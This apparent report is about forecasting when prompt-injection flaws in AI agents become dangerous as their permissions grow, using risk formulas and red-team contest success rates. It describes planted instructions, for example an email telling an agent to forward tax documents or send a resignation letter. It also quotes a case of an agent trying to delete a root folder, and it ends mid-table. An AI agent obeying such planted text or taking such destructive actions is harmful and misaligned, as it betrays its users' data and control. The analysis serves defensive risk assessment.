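# Forecasting when accepted flaws in AI models become dangerous as agents gain permissions

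## What accepted flaws are and why their cost depends on permissions

An accepted flaw is a known, exploitable weakness in an AI model, or in a product built on one, that the developer or deployer has chosen not to fix for now. The best-known example is that language models tend to follow instructions hidden in the material they process. Companies ship products with this weakness because the expected damage looks tolerable. Forecasting when it will stop being tolerable requires separate estimates of how easily someone can exploit the flaw and how much damage the product could do if they did, since either can change without the other.

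OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about a web browser with an AI model that can operate it, gives the example of an email containing a line that tells any AI reading it to ignore the user and forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. If the user pastes the email into a chatbot that can only answer, and the model obeys the line, the user gets a strange reply or a misleading summary. That can do some harm, but no documents leave, because the chatbot has no files and no way to send mail. If the same model has access to the user's files and outgoing mail, and obeys the line while summarising unread messages, it finds the documents and sends them. The email and the model are the same in both cases, and the model may be equally likely to obey, so the difference in harm comes from the permissions.

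### Agents, tools and permissions

An agent is a language model with tools that let it act. A tool is an operation outside the model that the model can call; *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives reading, sending an email and transferring funds as examples. The model writes a structured request that names the operation and its details, and ordinary software carries it out. The result is added to the text that the model reads before it picks the next step. Nobody fixes the order of these calls in advance. Since the text includes retrieved documents and web pages, anyone who can write in one of them may be able to influence the next call.

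A permission is anything an agent may read, change or trigger without fresh approval, including data, passwords, network access and tools. An agent that must ask before each payment doesn't have permission to pay, provided the person asked actually reads the request. Autonomy is how much an agent does before a person is next involved. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo et al., 2025) sorts agents into five levels of autonomy, from scripted question-answering bots to hypothetical lifelong assistants, with memory, planning and tools added along the way. A forecaster does better to treat permissions and autonomy separately. An agent that works alone for hours but is confined to one folder has a great deal of autonomy and almost no permissions, while an assistant that handles one request at a time may be able to read ten years of someone's mail.

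Prompt injection is the attack in the tax-document example: someone plants instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. Security researchers call it indirect when the attacker reaches the agent only through that material. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) treats prompt injection as a case of an older problem, the "confused deputy", in which a program with legitimate authority misuses it for someone who has none. According to the paper, a manipulated agent with tools can take wrong actions where it would otherwise produce wrong text, and the result is worse when its permissions exceed the task or outlast it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that agents keep memories and partial plans from step to step. A planted instruction can therefore keep affecting an agent after it has moved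 on from the page that contained the instruction.

A no-adversary failure is harm or near-harm that an agent causes without an attacker, such as deleting a live database. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who said a cybersecurity team had flagged the developer's agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", the directory that holds everything else on a machine. An agent's permission to delete files determines how much could be lost in such a case, just as it does in an attack.

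*Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (Shen, Dai and colleagues) offers some evidence on how much of the danger lies in the connection between model and tools. It traces 221 vulnerabilities from 50 popular open-source agent applications to their components, placing only three in the model and 68 in the tools. In 52 of those 68, the application had passed the model's output straight to a tool without proper filtering. The most common type of vulnerability, with 48 cases, let an attacker run their own code, and these cases averaged 9.24 on the standard ten-point severity scale. The count of three probably understates the model's part, because the study drew on vulnerability databases and bug reports, which mostly record software faults rather than a model's readiness to follow planted text. But the 52 cases show how the two combine, since attackers can manipulate a model's output in any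 application and can use it to break in where a developer has connected it to something powerful. *Agent Audit* (Zhang and Nian, 2026) takes a similar view of where failures arise, so its scanner for agent software looks for exposed credentials and excessive privileges as well as dangerous code.

### Why known flaws stay open

Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. A model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably shows which words the model should obey. Training can make the model obey planted instructions less often, but can't guarantee that it never will. OpenAI launched the Atlas browser in October 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that security researchers soon showed how a few words hidden in a Google Doc could steer the browser's agent. That December, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever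 to be fully "solved" and compared it to scams aimed at people.

OpenAI had by then built an automated attacker, a language model that proposed a planted instruction, watched a simulation of how the browser agent would respond, then revised the instruction and tried again. In one attack it found, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on the reply, the agent reads a malicious email in the user's inbox and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also advised users to stay logged out of websites when the task allows, check confirmation requests carefully and give narrow instructions. Logging out limits what the agent can reach if it is fooled, though it doesn't make the agent harder to fool.

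The Decoder objected to the comparison with scams because people can learn to spot a scam, whereas only OpenAI can repair its model. It argued that the comparison therefore shifts responsibility onto users or suggests that some failures are acceptable. That is a fair complaint about who should be responsible, but it doesn't change the forecast, because The Decoder also assumes that the flaw will remain unfixed. It concludes that agents are hard to justify for banking or confidential documents. Even so, one developer whom Lee and colleagues interviewed was working on an agent that handled bank transactions.

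Restrictions also make agents less useful. Blocking an agent from a mailbox keeps it from leaking the mail, but also from sorting it. Competition makes companies less willing to accept this tradeoff, though its effect is easier to infer than to document. Brave, a browser company that had earlier disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser, warned that all AI-powered browsers are open to indirect prompt injection, according to Fortune. If every product has this weakness, a company that withholds features until it has a fix loses customers to rivals who don't wait, and those customers are no safer.

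### What developers fix and what they leave

The study by Lee and colleagues gives the closest inside view of these decisions. They interviewed 35 IBM developers, all from different product teams, who had addressed risks in user-facing agents. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their product and explained the order. Each then chose one risk their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences and the controls on both.

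Developers mostly prioritized risks that could affect the product's success. Fourteen gave priority to risks that would hurt the quality of the agent's work, 13 to risks that would put users off, 12 to failures in live use and 11 to breaches of regulation. Some of these concerns involved security. Fourteen of the 35 developers worried about agents leaking company secrets or personal information, and ten about attacks on, or damage to, the systems their agents were connected to. Developers paid little attention to harms further from the product, such as lost jobs and the wider privacy of end users. One put off dealing with the risk of an agent exploiting its users' trust, calling it "much longer along the road map, not right now".

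The reasons for leaving a risk alone were more varied, and a single developer could give several.

| Reason for not acting on a risk | Developers who raised it, of 35 |
|---|---|
| Controls add engineering work, at first and in upkeep | 22 |
| The risk seems to belong to another team or function | 15 |
| Controls make the agent less capable | 12 |
| Other business goals come first | 10 |
| Time is short | 9 |
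| Extra checks cost computing time and money | 6 |
| Teams that share a system have different priorities | 6 |

"The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is," one developer said. Another developer depended on another team's tool, which had a vulnerability in its code. The tool's owners didn't consider it a priority, so the developer's team had to look for workarounds. In this case, one team accepted a flaw that another team was exposed to.

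One result was that several developers gave a risk more weight because nobody yet understood how to control it, and gave less weight to risks that looked simple to fix. Some of the flaws left open in agent products may therefore be ones that a team could fix in a week.

The controls that developers did use tended to reduce agents' autonomy. Developers required human approval for risky actions, limited the choice of tools or replaced the agent's own planning with a fixed workflow. Seventeen developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because one language model was checking another. One, whose team relied on a printed disclaimer, called it "a crappy solution".

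All this evidence comes from one company, and the counts show how many people raised a theme in conversation, which is only a loose guide to how common it is. The researchers also recruited people who had already worked on agent risks, so developers elsewhere may well leave more flaws unfixed. Shen and colleagues' classification of how developers respond to vulnerability reports includes one category for those who admit the problem but do nothing concrete about it, and another for those who ignore or dispute the report.

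### Accepted flaws as a kind of debt

Software engineers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but add work later. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in a 1992 conference report on WyCash, a financial application, according to his list of *Papers, Talks and Position Statements*. He compared shipping first-time code to borrowing, because it gets the product out sooner but makes every later change take more work until someone cleans up the code. *Technical Debt* (Fowler, 2019) gives the example of a feature that would take four days to add to clean code but takes six in messy code. The extra two days are the interest. Cleaning up the code takes five days, so doing it first is slower for one feature (nine days against six) but faster for three similar features (17 days against 18).

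In 2015 D. Sculley and colleagues at Google applied the metaphor of technical debt to machine learning, where systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code plus others that come from their data. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) screened 1,351 search results from four databases, kept 60 studies, and identified 31 kinds of AI technical debt, which they group by root cause into seven classes. They link these debts to six safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities. Glue code, the improvised code that holds separate components together, appears in 18 of the 60 studies, and inadequate testing in 17. These counts reflect what researchers write about, which may not be what costs companies most.

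The catalogue mostly lists faults in code, data and working practice. The entry closest to the problem of permissions is "undeclared consumers", which six of the studies discuss. Sculley's team used the term for other systems that start to rely on a model's output without the model's makers knowing. A weakness in the model then affects systems that nobody considered when they accepted it. Much the same happens when a deployer connects a model with an accepted flaw to a payment system.

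Accepting a flaw is like taking on debt in that it saves something now but can cause growing problems later. The comparison also holds for who bears those problems. *Managing Technical Debt*, a 2012 article for working engineers, observes that the person who takes on the debt can usually pass the consequences to others, including users, and that this encourages borrowing. The article's main example involves a small forecast of the kind discussed here. The University of California, Berkeley, knew that its email system was close to capacity. Its chief information officer declined to spend a million dollars on an upgrade that would serve for only 12 months before a planned replacement, betting that the limited capacity would not cause a failure in that time. In November 2011, two disks failed during a historic peak in use, and the system went down.

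Accepted flaws differ from loans in how interest comes due. A loan has a set rate and schedule. Fowler points out that technical debt already departs from this, because interest comes due only when someone works on the messy code, however much time passes. Accepted flaws depart further because the harm can come without warning. The developer in Fowler's example loses two days and notices, but the deployer of a flawed agent may lose nothing for two years and then lose a customer database in an afternoon, with no smaller losses beforehand to show how large the debt had become.

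In 2010, the software consultant Steve Freeman proposed a better financial model, the unhedged call option, and credited the idea to Chris Matts, as InfoQ's *Is Unhedged Call Options a Better Metaphor for Bad Code?* (2014) recounts. Someone who sells a call option takes a fee today and gives the buyer the right to purchase something later at a set price. If the seller doesn't own the thing and its price soars, the seller's loss is unlimited. If the buyer never uses the option, the seller keeps the fee as profit. Freeman was describing untested code, but the model also fits an accepted flaw fairly well. The deployer's fee is a product that ships early and does more. The attacker holds the option and chooses when to use it. Each new permission raises the value of what the attacker can demand, while the terms of the deployer's original sale stay the same.

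The debt can also grow or shrink without the deployer doing anything. When OpenAI retrained the Atlas agent and sent the new version to every user, the debt shrank for everyone relying on the agent. Waiting is therefore more sensible than it would be with messy code, which stays messy until someone fixes it. But the same post notes that an automated attacker improves as its underlying models improve, so progress in AI can also enlarge the debt.

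One company's messy code slows down that company, but a model serves thousands of products, and a prompt injection that works on it may work on a large share of them in the same week. A deployer who judges the risk product by product will miss this. A bank makes the same mistake if it treats its mortgages as unrelated, because a widespread fall in house prices can lead many borrowers to default at once.

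### Normalisation of deviance

People can grow more relaxed about a flaw that hasn't changed. The usual explanation comes from *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* accident. On earlier space shuttle flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The design didn't allow for this erosion, but the shuttles returned safely, and engineers and managers came to treat it as an acceptable risk. In January 1986, on an unusually cold morning, a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which a group departs from its own standard, suffers no harm, and gradually takes the departure as the standard. Luu's *Normalization of deviance* (2015) applied the idea to software companies, mainly through workplace anecdotes, before anyone was deploying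 language-model agents.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied the idea of the normalization of deviance to AI in a December 2025 essay, which Willison (2025) quotes and discusses in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that companies treat a model's output as dependable when it isn't, especially when an attacker is involved, and let that output trigger actions with real consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they lower their guard or drop human review because "it worked last time", and come to treat the absence of a successful attack as proof of security. Willison, a programmer who had long worried about the same thing, wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it caused economic harm large enough to make headlines.

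This is a persuasive description of how human review erodes, though it is still one essay's interpretation of how vendors behave. The drift could be measured, for instance by tracking how often users approve an agent's requests without opening them. The shuttle comparison is imperfect in other respects. NASA had a norm to deviate from, but nine of the 35 developers in the IBM study described agents as too new for their organisations to have established practices, so in many teams there is no standard to slip from. Vendors also don't always accept flaws through gradual drift. OpenAI made a deliberate, if disputable, decision to keep selling its product after stating publicly that the flaw would probably never go away entirely.

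NASA also had physical evidence of its problem, because engineers recovered the boosters and could see how far gas had eroded each O-ring. A planted instruction that an agent happens to ignore may leave no trace that anyone looks at, so a deployer can come close to a serious loss and have nothing to inspect. Testing the agent with deliberate attacks provides some of this missing evidence.

The largest difference is that nobody was trying to make the O-rings fail. A safe flight was some evidence, though weak, about the next flight, because the same physics governed both. Whether an agent gets through a year without an incident depends on what attackers choose to do, and they may have left it alone because it held nothing worth stealing. Once its owner connects it to a payroll system, that reason is gone, and the year without incidents is very little evidence about the next one.

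## Defining the forecast: the flaw, the harm and the threshold

No one can check a forecast of when a flaw will become dangerous until someone defines what counts as danger. Willison (2026), in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. The worst version would be a worm, a prompt injection that copies itself into the software packages its victims can edit. Willison admitted to having predicted a headline-grabbing attack every six months without one arriving, but did not specify how large a loss would count or what source would settle the question.

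### Writing a question that someone can settle

The forecaster has to specify the flaw, the population of agents, the harm that counts, the period and the source that will determine whether the forecast came true. "Prompt injection" is too broad for most purposes. "Follows instructions planted in incoming email" is better, provided the forecaster also says whether it still counts as the same flaw after the vendor retrains the model.

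"AI agents" is too broad a population for a forecast. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) describes agents along seven dimensions, including how much an agent relies on outside data, how sensitive the data it can reach is and what actions it can take. A forecaster could use these to specify, for example, office assistants that read mail from strangers, can open a whole mailbox and can send mail without approval. The forecaster must also state whether the question covers agents with today's permissions or with whatever permissions they have by the end of the forecast period, because much of the risk may come from the change in permissions.

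Most drafts go wrong in defining the harm. One example is *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, a question about damages over $100 million in 2026 on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. It counts cases in which an AI system acts in ways its developers didn't intend, but excludes damage from "misuse by humans". Suppose a thief plants an instruction in an invoice and an agent pays out $200 million. The developers didn't intend the payment, but a human misused the agent, so the question could be resolved either way. It also requires public documentation by 31 December 2026, the last day of the period, which leaves almost no time to document a theft in December.

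A forecast of financial harm also needs to define which losses count. After a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention, a commenter on *Probability of AI caused disaster*, which compares forecasts, asked whether a loss of around $1 trillion in the technology sector would count. The reply was that two of the questions compared didn't explicitly rule it out. For accepted flaws, it is usually best to count direct losses, such as stolen money and the cost of recovery, and to exclude falls in share prices.

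The forecast should also count only harm that has occurred. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development uses "incident" for an event that leads to harm and "hazard" for one that could plausibly lead to harm. A researcher's demonstration is at most a hazard, so it should not count.

The source used to settle a forecast deserves as much attention as the wording. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to write forecasting questions. They instructed it to define every relevant term and to use a source that will exist on the settlement date. They estimate that the forecasting site Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions. When an expert checked 100 of the system's questions,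 three needed annulling, all because data were missing. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the permitted sources for the other two didn't publish the required figures. The researchers also recommend replacing a vague event, such as "war", with a measurable part of it, such as more than ten missiles fired within 24 hours.

A company's own records, if it keeps them, are usually the best source on its agents. Ezell and colleagues say that to establish why an agent caused harm, an investigator needs logs of its activity, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Public databases rarely hold these. Even good logs may not be enough if the agent read a malicious web page whose author has since changed it, so the company should store what the agent read as well as what it did.

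A usable question might run as follows:

> In 2028, will Firm A's mail assistant cause direct losses of at least $5 million in a single incident by following an instruction planted in an incoming email, according to an outside investigator's report completed by 30 June 2029?

### The risk formula

To put a number on such a question, the forecaster can break the risk into factors and estimate each one:

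**Expected yearly loss = N × q × p × h × s**

Multiplying in this way has good precedent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often a chain of events starts by the probability that it runs to the end and by the harm that results. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers price agents from severity, probability and usage. The five-factor version extends these formulas by splitting the probability further, mainly to give permissions their own term. It has no track record yet.

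Take an invented firm whose assistant reads incoming mail and drafts replies, which an employee must then send.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| N | Agent runs in a year | 1,000,000 |
| q | Share of runs that meet a trigger (a planted instruction or a risky situation) | 1 in 50,000 |
| p | Chance that the flaw then fires | 1 in 10 |
| h | Chance that the agent's permissions let it do harm | 1 in 20 |
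| s | Average loss when it does harm | $20,000 |

The assistant encounters 20 planted instructions a year and obeys two. Employees catch most of the bad drafts, so harm occurs about once in ten years. The expected loss is $2,000 a year.

In 2028 the firm lets the assistant send replies itself. In 2029 it also gives the assistant access to a folder of contracts. Suppose the model, the number of runs and the number of planted instructions stay the same, so only h and s change. Suppose also that one in 50 harmful events costs $5 million in 2028, and one in 20 from 2029.

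| Year | New permission | h | s | Expected yearly loss | Expected $5 million losses per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | None | 0.05 | $20,000 | $2,000 | 0 |
| 2028 | Send mail without approval | 0.25 | $150,000 | $75,000 | 0.01 |
| 2029 onwards | Read the contracts folder | 0.50 | $350,000 | $350,000 | 0.05 |

The expected loss grows 175-fold even though the model is no easier to fool, so a security team that tested only how often the model obeys planted instructions would report no change.

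Permissions are easy to count twice in the formula. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) defines an attack's success rate as the share of trials in which the agent calls the tool the attacker wanted it to call. If the agent doesn't have that tool, the rate is zero however the attack is worded. This rate already combines p and h, so anyone who uses it for p should not multiply by h again for the same tool.

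Data from outside AI is often easier to use for the loss, s, than for the other factors. Trout and colleagues point out that a data breach costs much the same whether an agent or an employee caused it, which helps because public databases of AI incidents rarely if ever give exact costs. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), on insuring agents, uses loss records from ordinary software and cyber incidents to set the scale of losses, but doesn't treat them as direct evidence of how often agents will cause claims. That restriction is right, because the history of human error is little help in estimating how often a model obeys a stranger's email.

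### Three meanings of "dangerous"

The firm could call its assistant dangerous once a loss above a set size has happened, once the expected yearly loss exceeds the cost of repair or restriction, or once the yearly probability of a severe loss exceeds a stated tolerance. With the numbers above and some plausible limits, the first definition gives 2042, the second 2029 and the third 2028.

**First realised harm.** The chance that the firm has suffered at least one $5 million loss passes one half in 2042. If any loss counts, the date moves to early 2029. This definition is the easiest to check, because an event settles it, and it suits people who need to know when the public or a regulator is likely to react. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* is a forecast of this kind, and counts each death as $10 million. In a copy from October 2025, traders gave a 45% chance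 of such an incident by the end of 2027 and 54% by the end of 2028. But this definition gives the deployer poor warning, because the invented firm would probably run a 5% yearly risk of losing $5 million for more than a decade before a loss confirmed it.

One possible threshold is the point at which the **expected loss exceeds the cost** of preventing it. If having an employee approve outgoing mail costs $200,000 a year and prevents nearly all the harm, it isn't worth paying for in 2028, when the expected loss is $75,000, but it is in 2029. This test is sensible for a firm that could absorb any single loss, but not if one bad year would close the firm, or if the losses fall mainly on customers and the firm leaves them out of s.

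A firm can define the threshold as **the highest probability of a severe loss it will tolerate**. If it will accept at most a 0.5% chance per year of losing $5 million, it exceeds that threshold in 2028, when the chance reaches about 1%. Other industries with rare but severe accidents set thresholds this way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A firm that sets its tolerance per agent run instead of per year can double its yearly risk by doubling the number of runs, without exceeding the tolerance.

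Koessler and colleagues found no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm that AI companies would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a provider that defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but attaches no probability to it. A forecaster working for a deployer will usually have to ask its management what probability of harm it would accept. It is best to ask before making the estimate, because Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set in advance makes it harder to rationalise whatever risk is found. They also warn that such a limit creates an incentive to produce low estimates. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises leaving a margin of safety for uncertainty, so a firm with a tolerance of 0.5% might act when its estimate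 reaches 0.2%.

Mixing these definitions causes errors even when the benchmarks come from specialists. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compare the expected yearly harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks with the $1 billion figure in SB 53, a Californian AI safety law. They caution that the law's figure applies to a single incident, whereas theirs is a yearly total. A thousand losses of $1 million in a year would add up to $1 billion, but no single loss would be close to the law's threshold.

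No single event shows that an expected loss has passed $200,000 or that a probability has passed 0.5%. A forecast of either must therefore specify which calculation will settle it and who will do that calculation. Later losses can be evidence that the calculation was wrong. Murray and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistent yearly data show no such rise, the model's builders should review it.

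### What the formula hides

Multiplying averages works only if the factors are unrelated, and they often aren't. If nine agents each have an h of 0.01 and an s of $10,000, and a tenth has an h of 0.5 and an s of $1 million, the average h times the average s is about $6,400, but the average of the products is about $50,000. Agents with the widest permissions tend to be connected to something valuable, so the forecaster should calculate the risk for each type of agent and add up the results.

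The chance that the flaw fires may also depend on what the attacker asks for. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested 20 scenarios, and the attack never worked in five of them. Two of the five involved deleting emails or database records, and the paper suggests that safety training suppresses destructive actions more reliably than it suppresses sending data out. Twenty scenarios are too few to measure this difference well, but the results cast doubt on using a single p for every kind of harm.

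An average also doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year. From 2029, $250,000 of the invented firm's $350,000 expected yearly loss comes from the rare $5 million events. In about 19 years out of 20, no such event occurs and losses average roughly $100,000, so the forecast looks much too high. *Dark Speculation* (2025), on catastrophic AI risk, models the number of events and the size of each loss separately, which keeps the rare large losses visible. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates total risk when a few extreme losses dominate, and advise modelling those losses separately.

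Attackers cause the most trouble because they choose their targets. The example held q fixed when the assistant gained access to contracts. If attackers respond to that access by planting ten times as many instructions, the expected loss in 2029 is $3.5 million. Murray and colleagues leave a similar link out of their model, though they note that more people could be expected to attempt an attack when it is more likely to succeed.

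Terrorism analysts have argued over the same problem for years. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, warned that such formulas can fail to direct money to where it reduces risk most. A defender who protects one target may send the attacker to another. Barry Ezell and his co-authors, in *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*, defend probabilistic methods while acknowledging their limits, and want analysts to test alternatives alongside them. For agents, a reasonable compromise is to keep the formula but re-estimate q and p whenever h or s changes. Failures without an adversary, such as those caused by a confusing file name, need less of this care because no one is directing them at the agent with the most at stake.

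### One firm or a whole ecosystem

A forecast for one firm can use that firm's logs, list of permissions and tolerance. A forecast for everyone who uses agents has to rely on public figures, which may differ widely depending on who collected them. Anterola and colleagues note that the FBI recorded $16.6 billion in reported cybercrime losses in 2024, while a recent estimate puts worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). The two figures cover different places and costs, so a forecast question about "cybercrime losses" with no further definition could have two answers about 30 times apart.

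If 1,000 firms ran the invented assistant and attacks on them were independent, they would expect ten $5 million losses between them in 2028. The first loss would almost certainly come that year, although each firm's own even-odds date would still be 2042. News of that first loss would be no reason for another firm to raise its own risk estimate, unless the attack showed that the firm had estimated q or p too low.

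Losses are less likely to be independent when firms share a model. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that works on all 1,000 firms at once. The expected number of losses in 2028 is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000, together costing $5 billion. Each firm's own forecast is the same in both cases, but an insurer covering all of them faces a very different risk. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. They judge that the risk of such linked losses is low or manageable for now because most deployments are narrow, but they expect that to change quickly as companies depend more on the same few models.

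## Measuring how often a flaw can be exploited

In the risk formula, p is the chance that a flaw takes effect once something has triggered it. The invented firm assumed this was one in ten. For prompt injection, forecasters can use measurements instead, because several organisations have attacked AI models many thousands of times and published the share of attempts that worked. But an attack success rate equals p only under the test's conditions. Changing the attackers' skill, the safeguards they face, the definition of success or the number of tries they get can each change the rate tenfold.

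### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) provides the most useful public data. The data come from a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, run by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, sponsored it. The 464 participants attempted 271,588 attacks on 13 models without knowing which model was which, and 8,648 attacks (about 3.2%) succeeded.

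The contest had 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as email or shopping services, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through its screen. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and gave the attacker one place to write, such as an email or a web page. The attacker had to get the agent to take a specific harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read so the user would miss it. In most scenarios, the attacker also had to keep the agent's final reply from giving the user any sign that something was wrong.

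No model resisted every attack. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of roughly 19,600 against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan excluded four opening-round scenarios from these rates. In the other 37, attackers beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in every scenario and Opus 4.5 in 13. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool use, 3.1% on screen use and 2.5% on coding, but Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 16.2% of the time on screen tasks. A forecaster whose agent works through a browser should use its model's screen-use rate, if there is one, rather than the average.

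The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated from all attempts or only from those submitted for judging. Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it. Dziemian and colleagues divide the successes by all attempts. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would have given 12.8%.

The concealment rule also lowers the figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but met the conditions on its final reply in only about half of those cases, so its rate was 8.5%. Opus 4.5 met the conditions in 23.7% of such cases, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, about four times its headline rate. Hidden attacks are the main concern when an employee reads every draft before it goes out. If the assistant sends mail by itself, the documents have gone before anyone reads its reply, so the higher rate,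 which counts every harmful action, is the better estimate of p.

The rules favoured attackers in most respects. They could read the whole conversation before writing, knew exactly which action the agent had to take and could see which tools it had been using. Most real attackers would have to find these things out or guess. Gray Swan also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models. Reasoning made attacks somewhat less successful against Kimi K2, the one model that the researchers compared with and without it. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. That seems right given what the attackers knew, but it is doubtful given their skill, because the rates average over everyone who took part, including beginners, and a few skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the results. The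 average is therefore not a reliable ceiling for forecasting how often a competent attacker would succeed.

Rerunning successful attacks may give a better estimate of what competent attackers can do. The researchers took 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model and ran them against all the models. Opus 4.5 failed against 2.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro against 45%, both about five times the contest rate. (The set included attacks that had first succeeded on the model under test, which raises the figures a little for Opus and more for Gemini.) The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time, whereas none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An attacker who can beat the most robust model can probably beat the rest with little extra effort, so a deployer gains less than it might hope from using a model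 that few people bother to attack.

### From one attempt to a campaign

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
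| 3.2% (all models together) | 28% | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. At Opus 4.5's rate, that takes about 140 attempts. The lower rate helps, particularly if the deployer can notice and block the attacker first, but it only delays an attacker who can keep trying for free. To calculate expected yearly loss, the forecaster needs only p, because the calculation adds up all the successes. The campaign figure matters when one success can do all the damage, as with a leak of the whole customer database.

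Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the danger. It overstates the danger when some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a model obeys planted instructions 1% of the time in half of its tasks and never in the other half. Its average rate is 0.5%, which the formula converts to a 39% chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 attempts. If the attacker picks one task at random and makes every attempt on it, the actual chance is 32%. After 1,000 attempts it is 50%, while the formula gives 99%.

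Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that when the model carried out tasks through a screen without safeguards, an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, success would have been practically certain long before the 200th, but about a fifth of attacks still failed after 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the figure at 200 attempts to 57.1%. Reporting success at several attempt counts, as Anthropic did, lets a forecaster read off the campaign rate without assuming independence.

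The formula understates the danger when attackers learn from their failures or copy what works. In the contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. For several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, successes came faster somewhere between the 4,000th and 9,000th attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found effective approaches and were reusing them. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Once an attacker finds an attack like that, the next attempt has a higher than 0.5% chance of working. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

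k is also easy to get wrong. Someone attacking the invented firm's mail assistant may see no reply and learn nothing from a failure. But if the assistant runs on a model that anyone can rent, the attacker can fail 500 times in private and send the firm only the email that worked. The firm's logs would show one attempt. The forecaster should count the private attempts in k when estimating whether the attacker will ever find a working attack, and use a much higher p for the emails that arrive.

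### What zero successes allow

Some tests produce no successful attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports one such test of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In auto mode, an automated check reviews each action before the agent takes it, so the user doesn't have to approve it. Anthropic commissioned a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to compare Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts, and withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. In a real product, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or enabling financial fraud.

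| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% for each |
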